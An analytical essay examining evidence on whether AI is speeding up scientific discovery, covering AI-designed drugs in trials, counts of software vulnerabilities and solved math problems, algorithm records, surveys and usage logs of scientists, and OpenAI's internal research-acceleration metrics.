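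In two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it directly against deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb already sells as Sotyktu. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Zasocitinib had earlier outperformed another approved drug, Amgen's Otezla (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

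How much AI contributed to zasocitinib is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which identified the drug in 2020, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts only rentosertib as an AI drug in Phase 3. AIAIAI.FYI's tracker also includes zasocitinib and GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". The number of AI drugs that have reached Phase 3 could be one or three, depending on the definition.

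The comparison with deucravacitinib is still unusually useful because both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so the choice of target can't explain why zasocitinib works better. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long the effect lasts. Both are properties of the molecule, which Nimbus used computation to improve. A better molecule can evidently help patients a lot even when the target is familiar. But this is only one pair of drugs, and the designers of zasocitinib may have learned from deucravacitinib.

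Zasocitinib is weaker evidence of speed. The modeling behind it began around 2016, so about 11 years will have passed by the time the FDA decides. Finding the molecule took about four years, no faster than traditional discovery, but zasocitinib is likely to reach patients years before rentosertib, whose discovery took 18 months. The two drugs treat different diseases, so the comparison isn't fair, but it illustrates that the speed of discovery can have little effect on when a drug reaches patients.

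### Drugs that failed

Several AI-derived drugs have failed or been abandoned.

| Drug | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Dropped after Phase 1 despite good safety |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Missed its efficacy goals in April 2023 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Safe, but little evidence of benefit; dropped in 2025 |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | Did not get past an early trial in ALS |
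| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Stopped in August 2025 after two deaths |

In September 2024, Recursion released results showing that REC-994, a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, was safe, but there was little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). BEN-2293 had a similar problem, according to IntuitionLabs. Exscientia stopped developing a drug that blocks a protein called A2A after a competitor's data suggested that blocking it had limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. A better molecule might not have helped, because the doubt was about the target. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) lists the failure of VRG50635 in ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among the setbacks.

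These cases mostly fit Santoro's argument that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong, and that AI has helped mainly with the molecule. His further claim that AI has "largely conquered" failures of the first kind is hard to accept given what happened with SGR-2921. Doctors attributed the two deaths to the treatment, although blocking the target could have caused them, rather than a flaw in this molecule. The Phase 1 figures don't support such a strong claim either, since three of 24 drugs failed.

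Nobody can estimate a failure rate from a list like this. Most conventional drugs fail too, and journalists are more likely to report the failure of a drug that a company promoted as an AI breakthrough. Lists of promising AI drugs have the same weakness. *Computer-aided drug discovery* includes such a list and warns readers not to take it as evidence that AI improves success rates.

### What an earlier start is worth

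Suppose discovery normally takes five years and the path from Phase 1 to approval takes another 10.5. Cutting discovery to 18 months shortens the total from 15.5 years to 12, which makes the whole process 1.29 times as fast. The survey's estimate of the usual discovery time is shorter, at about 3.25 years. Cutting that to 1.25 years shortens the total from 13.75 years to 11.75, which makes the process 1.17 times as fast. Getting a working drug 2 to 3.5 years sooner would matter a great deal to someone with a fatal lung disease, but it is far from the tenfold acceleration that Amodei predicted.

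Time saved later in development counts as much as time saved in discovery. The gaps between trials shrank by 15 months after 2022, more than a third of the 3.5 years saved in the first example, then grew by three months in 2025. A company that speeds up discovery but then waits a year for funding to start Phase 2 loses much of the time it saved.

AI could also raise the success rate. Santoro reports that BCG estimated AI might roughly double the chance that a drug entering trials reaches the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. This estimate assumes that AI drugs will succeed in Phase 3 as often as other drugs have, which nobody can check yet.

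A higher success rate in Phase 1 also saves less money than one might expect. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1, $13 million in Phase 2 and at least $20 million in Phase 3. Together with the FDA's success rates (27.5% for Phase 3), these figures give the trial cost per drug that passes all three phases, including the trials of drugs that fail.

| Scenario | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Total cost |
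|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA success rates | 15.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 | $279 million |
| Phase 1 rate rises from 70% to 88% | 12.5 | 11.0 | 3.6 | $266 million |
| Phase 2 rate rises from 33% to 50% | 10.4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | $209 million |

The Phase 1 improvement saves about 5%, because each success still takes the same number of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. The Phase 2 improvement is slightly smaller in percentage points but saves 25%. The real cost of a new drug is much higher, because these figures leave out laboratory work and the cost of tying up money for years, and many drugs need more than one Phase 3 trial. Expensive laboratory work would make the Phase 1 improvement more valuable, because fewer candidates would have to reach Phase 1 for each success, but AI is also making that work cheaper.

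## Counts of discoveries over time

Drug approvals take too long to reveal much about recent AI systems. Software vulnerabilities, proofs and faster algorithms appear every month, so researchers can plot them over time and look for a change in slope after capable AI arrives. Cunningham and Rush (2026) did this with public records in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August note for METR. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics and no clear change in algorithms. Major results in the next three months strengthened the evidence for an acceleration in mathematics and ended the flat trend in one of the algorithm series.

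### Looking for a change of slope

A basic version of the test assumes that discoveries grew at a steady rate before AI and lets that rate change at time T:

expected discoveries per year = exp(a + bt + c × max(0, t − T))

Here t is time in years, a sets the starting level, b is the old growth rate and c is the extra growth after T. If c is 0.7, the count is twice the old trend after one year and four times after two. Cunningham and Rush plotted each series and looked for such a bend, with January 2026 as the likely date. AI agents collected and analyzed the data. The two researchers audited the results but expect some mistakes remain.

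This test uses the old trend as its counterfactual. It has no control group, so c includes the effects of everything else that changed around the same time, such as a larger budget for finding software flaws. However, the test covers both results that people reached with AI's help and those an AI system found alone, without anyone separating the two.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. Public databases give each one an identifier called a CVE, which makes vulnerabilities easy to count. The table compares the 2026 counts in the METR note, converted to a yearly rate, with the totals for 2025.

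| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | 2026 rate ÷ 2025 rate | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 | 1.3% |

The last column is an unreliable measure of how much AI contributed. Without the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, the count for less than six months is 21, still almost five times the 2025 rate. Either many people used AI without mentioning it, or people searched harder for other reasons. The credits are also uncertain, because the only evidence for 14 of the 15 is that the finder works for an AI security company.

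In cURL, the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from two in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. But 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were rated low, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across the databases that record severity, the more serious categories generally grew more slowly than the less serious ones.

The rise continued into the fall. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. No single program accounts for much of it. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, whose Glasswing program searches widely used software for flaws, with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total.

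Researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge in vulnerability counts to level off once AI has worked through old code, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws and its developers add five a year. A tool that finds 80% of the flaws present each year would find 84 in the first year, 21 in the second and eight in the third. The tool would be just as good in the third year, but the count would have fallen by 90%. A steep rise can therefore come from clearing a backlog, and it is little help in predicting the pace after that.

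### Attacks and repairs

Discovering a flaw matters most if attackers would otherwise have used it, and it protects people only if someone fixes the flaw. The number of attacks has grown more slowly than the number of discoveries, though sources disagree about how much more slowly.

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months but only 10% more exploited vulnerabilities. Talos found that CVEs rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose faster, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. That is a 67% increase in the yearly rate.

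By November, VulnCheck was reporting that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of flaws. Because the total number of flaws had doubled, that share amounts to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670. This increase is much larger than the 37% rise in the government's catalog, possibly because VulnCheck uses a broader definition of exploitation. Attacks can also come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the 2026 figures will probably grow.

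Even a low number of attacks is ambiguous, because it could mean that most of the new flaws are harmless or that companies repaired them in time. Microsoft's October release had 1,415 advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of repairs in an update is misleading because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. The flaws AI finds don't seem very different from the rest in this respect. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that about 1% of them had been used in attacks by July.

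Repairs could also fall behind. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else, and finding flaws faster gives that person more work. Counts of discoveries may hide any backlog. Microsoft's, for instance, include a flaw only after the company has fixed and disclosed it.

### Lists of open problems

Mathematicians have published lists of unsolved problems for more than a century. These lists are useful for measuring progress because their authors chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would be good at.

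The longest list in the METR note is drawn from the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it on Thomas Bloom's website, and found one increase in 2024 and another in 2026, when solutions credited to AI surged. Bloom warns against using the site this way, because a problem may have been solved decades before anyone told him. The 2024 increase is unexplained. It may be an early effect of AI, or it may show that the count can rise without AI.

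Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, has better dates but far fewer solutions. Mathematicians solved 13 from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, two more and half of a third were solved, with AI contributing to one of the two and to the half. Even if the half counts as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in a period that long about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

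Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems now provides much stronger evidence. By August 2026 five had been resolved, four of them without AI. The fifth was the Jacobian conjecture, to which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample in 2026. Two more were solved that autumn. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on November 20. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

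Three of Smale's problems were solved in one year, after four in the previous 27, and this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. At the old rate, three or more would be solved in the same year only about once in 2,000 years. But AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems, so a list of famous problems may exaggerate the acceleration in mathematics as a whole. The Open Problems Project, a less famous list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions by August, 13 of them from before 2011 and none credited to AI.

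Preprint counts have also changed, although preprints are not discoveries. Monthly submissions in combinatorics averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found little sign of faster growth in preprints outside AI, so an analysis done a few months too early could have missed the change.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

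The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge directed the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

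He published the proof, which resolved a 167-year-old problem, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, after independent mathematicians had run several proof checkers on it, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof.

In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. None of the three had a Lean version. A count of announcements would have included all three, so counting checked proofs is safer.

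### Records in algorithms

Cunningham and Rush also tracked seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, and none showed a clear change in slope. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo rating scale between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. Its developers credited a language model in only one change to the main version, and that change made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, which solves planning problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025.

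The Gurobi figures end before January 2026, so they can't show whether there was a bend then. The record for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia hasn't been broken since October 2023, but the contest allows only a single ordinary processor and limits running time and memory, which rules out many AI methods. The contests to train small AI models quickly are a better test. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record for training an image classifier by 23%, to about two seconds. In the contest to train a small language model, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress.

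This is surprising because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported using AI to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at little expense. Perhaps few people have tried similar methods on the seven measures, or perhaps the best known results in the January study were easier to beat.

The seventh measure, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed a lot within weeks of the note. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n takes about eight times as many. The exponent, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. The best proved upper bound on ω fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024.

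On October 2, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which lowered the bound about 50 times as much as those six improvements combined. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof, and other mathematicians extended the result. Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

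On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that no faster method exists. If one did, applying it repeatedly would shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. The exponent ω is therefore exactly 9/4. OpenAI has also formalized this value in Lean.

According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the bound on such networks also answers a question from the 1970s about the size of circuits, which OpenAI had not noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. A list of announced results would have missed the bound as a separate discovery.

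The problem of ω is solved, so its record can't improve again and its line will stay flat. This was the largest advance among the seven measures, but ω is also the measure furthest from practical use. The discovery won't speed up Gurobi or Stockfish because, as Maier explains, the theorem is about how the number of operations grows for extremely large tables and doesn't change practical computing.

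### Why some counts rose more than others

One possible explanation for the difference is spending. In April 2026, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and repairing software flaws, and nobody offered anything similar for improving Stockfish. If spending explains the difference, the counts measure how hard people tried as well as how good AI is. Researchers could check this by recording the computing cost and number of attempts for each discovery, including failed attempts. They could also compare the problems on a list that AI systems have tried with those they haven't, which would serve as a rough control group.

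Secrecy could hide progress in algorithms in particular. Companies that train AI models benefit from efficient algorithms and have no duty to publish them. Google has said that its AlphaEvolve system made one operation 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%, but a gain like this doesn't appear in any of the seven series. For software flaws, the incentives favor disclosure, because users have to know about a flaw before they can install the repair.

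The counts also come mostly from fields where results are easy to check. Cunningham and Rush point out that in physics, chemistry and biology, other scientists usually judge work on its qualities rather than by a single number that could be plotted. Easy checking also helps AI directly, because a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. AI therefore probably helps most in the fields with good counts, so an acceleration there may not extend to medicine or materials.

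### Solved problems and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had a new idea, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying that idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medalists worry that AI will produce answers faster than people can do this work.

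The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, ten weeks later, is an extreme example. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the opposing view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb, so formally verified machine proofs add to what mathematicians can use. His employer competes to produce such proofs, but his argument is strong because a checked proof has passed the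 test that mathematics treats as decisive, whoever found it. Many published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption, even if nobody ever reads the proof's 17 million lines.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that many mathematicians, himself included, care mainly about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end. He does agree that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. A count of discoveries would not include this kind of learning. For example, at about 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

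M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medalists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Measuring understanding would require other data, such as how often mathematicians reuse an AI proof's methods in other proofs, or how many years pass before someone can teach the proof.

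## Surveys of scientists and records of AI use

Economists can survey scientists or look at what they type into AI systems to learn how researchers spent their time and which parts of the work AI made easier, which a count of discoveries doesn't show. In the fall of 2026, three AI companies published large studies of this kind, and OpenAI also released records of its own staff's research. These companies sell the tools they study, but hardly anyone else has the records.

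Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI in Science: Early Insights* for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. *Science at the Frontier*, by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), studies academics who use ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers scientists who use its Claude models.

| Company | Data | Who is included |
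|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 million Gemini interactions, filtered for scientific work | Gemini users of all kinds |
| Google | Survey of 637 scientists | US and UK researchers from online panels |
| OpenAI | More than 500,000 scientific messages | 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions | Users with individual plans |
| Anthropic | Survey of 528 scientists | Mostly active AI users in life and health sciences |

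### Seven hours a week

The scientists in Google's survey said AI saves them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Doing a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours would be a speed-up of 1.18 times.

Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours they reported saving include checking time, someone who spends a quarter of those hours on checking saves 5.25 hours, and the speed-up falls to 1.13.

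People can also misjudge how much time they save. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down. Seven hours is about 16% of a 45-hour week, so an error as large as theirs would cancel the whole gain. A bigger survey wouldn't fix this. It would reduce random error, but with 637 people that is only about four points on a percentage. Google's recruitment method is a larger concern because, as Hall notes, online panels may attract too many frequent AI users.

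Scientists can probably judge where their work is stuck better than how many hours AI has saved them. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

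If a laboratory can't run more tests, a longer list of hypotheses will lead to more validated results only if the laboratory can pick better ones. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though many seem worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, so the hypotheses they choose to test might be confirmed more often but matter less.

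The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs. Even before AI, many laboratories had more ideas than they could test, and a funding cut or a broken microscope would also lengthen a backlog. A comparison with scientists who rarely or never use AI would help, but they make up only 7% of the sample, or about 46 people. A percentage based on so few people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

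### What scientists ask AI to do

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. To find the scientific work among the 15 million Gemini interactions, Codreanu and colleagues removed personal and educational uses, kept occupations where research is common, and then applied a classifier for science. They found that scientists use LLMs mainly for general analysis, coding and writing, and use specialized models for predictions and for generating or classifying data. Surveyed scientists used specialized models about as much as coding assistants, so chatbot records miss a large part of AI use in science, including most uses of tools like AlphaFold.

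Liao and colleagues found that more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT involve reading and writing. Scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. When they are working on a specific question, they typically supply the idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. This rate is only a rough measure of how much supervision the AI needs, because a follow-up may mean either that the answer was wrong or that it was good enough to be worth developing. The rate also misses scientists who got a useless answer and gave up.

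In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This forecast comes from people who had enrolled in a program, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, that gives researchers free access to the company's leading models. Scientists who see no use for AI have little reason to join.

Anthropic's records cover August and September 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model read each session and recorded only labels for the field and the task. The labels come from SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks that its creators built with a language model and checked against papers and laboratory protocols. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports a test on 5,000 artificial sessions with known labels. The labeling model chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%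 of the time, so the figures for broad categories are more reliable than those for individual tasks.

SciNet also estimates how researchers divide their research time, not counting teaching, peer review and other duties. The table compares these estimates with the share of sessions in each category.

| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
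| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The 528 surveyed scientists ranked ideas and data gathering as mattering most to research results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists use Claude least for these two activities, relative to the time the activities take. For data gathering, the obvious reason is that much of the work is physical. Use of Claude for ideas is harder to count, because a scientist may have an idea during a session that the classifier labels as data analysis.

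Reading and writing rank highest in OpenAI's study, while data analysis ranks highest in Anthropic's, but these results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI averaged across scientists, whereas Anthropic counted sessions, so heavy users have more influence on Anthropic's figures. The products also attract different people. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions.

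Neither count measures time saved. A two-minute question about a statistical test and an afternoon of cleaning a dataset each count as one session. An activity could also have a large share because the AI does it badly and scientists have to keep trying.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic also estimated how much AI could increase scientists' research output, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. If scientists fully used AI's current abilities, it could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%, and output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics and 1.96 times as high in computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output in both fields would be 15 to 16 times as high.

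The estimates start from SciNet's figures for the hours that each task takes. An LLM then rates how well AI could do the tasks, and an economic model converts the result into output. Anthropic gives its equations in a 45-page appendix, but a simple formula comes close to the headline figures. If AI takes over a share s of the hours, each project needs only 1 − s as much human time, so the same scientists can complete more projects:

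output multiple = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI takes over 52% of the hours, output is multiplied by 2.08, slightly above Anthropic's figure for statistics. A sixteenfold gain requires AI to take over 93.75% of the hours, leaving people with 6.25%. If people had to keep twice that share, 12.5%, output would rise only eightfold.

The formula assumes that people spend no time on the work AI takes over, but the scientists in Google's survey spend part of the time they save on checking. If c is the fraction of the saved time spent on checking, the multiple becomes 1 / (1 − s(1 − c)).

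| Share of hours AI takes over | No checking | A tenth of saved time | A quarter of saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 38% | 1.61 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| 52% | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 93.75% | 16.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Checking the AI's work modestly reduces the gain in the twofold scenario, but it cuts the gain in the sixteenfold scenario to between threefold and sixfold. A sixteenfold gain therefore requires AI that can do the work and that people barely have to check.

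The estimated gain also depends on the LLM's ratings. If the LLM rates half of a field's work as doable by AI but the true share is 40%, the gain is 1.67 instead of 2. Anthropic found that tasks in the top fifth of the ratings made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. This suggests that the ratings are related to real usefulness, although people also try AI on tasks it does poorly.

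The estimates also depend on how tasks are assumed to fit together. The simple formula assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of each task. Benjamin Jones, one of the study's three lead authors, made a more generous assumption in his 2025 model, where doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. With θ at −1 in that model, output would be multiplied by 4.3 if AI took over 52% of the work. The published scenarios are closer to the fixed-amounts assumption, so such a model could produce more optimistic figures.

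Even if an estimate of output is correct, results might not come sooner, because a biologist who has time to run twice as many three-month experiments still waits three months for each. Radar Digital notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic presents the figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

AI research needs no animals or patients, so agents could take over more of it than of most sciences. OpenAI published records from its research organization in two 2026 reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The November report divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs.

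The best-known input figure is from mid-August, when agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less than one. But running time is a poor measure of work done, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly points out that 3.1 times the agent time doesn't mean 3.1 times the scientific output. If a researcher has four agents try the same repair for an hour and keeps the best version, that adds four hours of running time but only one repair. A slow agent also adds more hours than a fast one for the same task.

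Spending has also risen. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, at least when their employer pays. But the amount of work done may not have risen fourfold, because switching to a more expensive model raises the bill for the same work.

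OpenAI classified the text that agents produced using a list of AI research activities from the research institute Epoch AI. Coding was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. This drop in demand for help is more informative than the amount of text agents produced.

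### Judging whether an agent succeeded

When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Researchers don't record whether each request succeeded, so OpenAI has to infer it. For the September report, an AI agent examined the sessions and classified their outcomes. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Suppose agents clearly complete 37 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 43, while the outcomes of the other 20 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. A classifier that counts plausible but wrong work as successful would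 add further error. Checking a random sample of its classifications with the researchers who set the tasks would give an estimate of this error.

The trend also depends on what researchers delegate. If agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and the easier kind grows from 20% to 50% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring grew at OpenAI between January and August, so a shift like this could explain some of the rise. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

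The bias could run the other way. As researchers come to trust agents, they hand over harder and vaguer tasks, which lowers the success rate even if the agents are improving. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour monitoring job is very different from three hours of work on serving code. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, or by applying October's success rates to March's mix of tasks. A true doubling seems plausible given how much coding agents improved in 2026, but the published trend alone doesn't establish the size of the improvement.

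A success rate also doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and delegating it takes 45 minutes of instructions and checking. If the agent fails, the researcher has to start over and spends three hours and 45 minutes in total.

| Agent's success rate | Average researcher time | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.06 hours | 0.98 |
| 25% | 3.00 hours | 1.00 |
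| 46% | 2.37 hours | 1.27 |
| 79% | 1.38 hours | 2.17 |

In this example, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% turns a slight loss of time into a useful gain, but it falls far short of doubling the speed. The example somewhat understates the benefit of using AI, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind and researchers can step in partway. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

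### Experiments, code and the capability index

OpenAI lists three outputs: lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index. Researchers produce code and experiments in their daily work, but these are still early steps toward a better model.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of its coding agent, Codex, rose as well. However, the company's computing power also grew greatly over the same period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents. The Rundown AI notes that this makes it difficult to tell how much of the growth came from agents.

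August also shows that the number of experiments gives little information about their content. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models, the Astra class, because of evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. August therefore had the most experiments per person even though much of the work on the most advanced models had stopped. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

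The capability index, the OpenAI ECI, comes closest to measuring a finished product, because it rates the models that the research produces. It is named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. A faster rise in the index after researchers adopted agents would be better evidence of acceleration than any count of code. That evidence would still need a counterfactual, since more computing power also produces better models. The index also lags behind the research, because a model released in November contains ideas from months earlier, when agents were weaker. And because the scale's units are arbitrary, a line that becomes twice as steep doesn't mean that research is going twice as fast.

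Software development outside the AI companies allows a more direct comparison between activity and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

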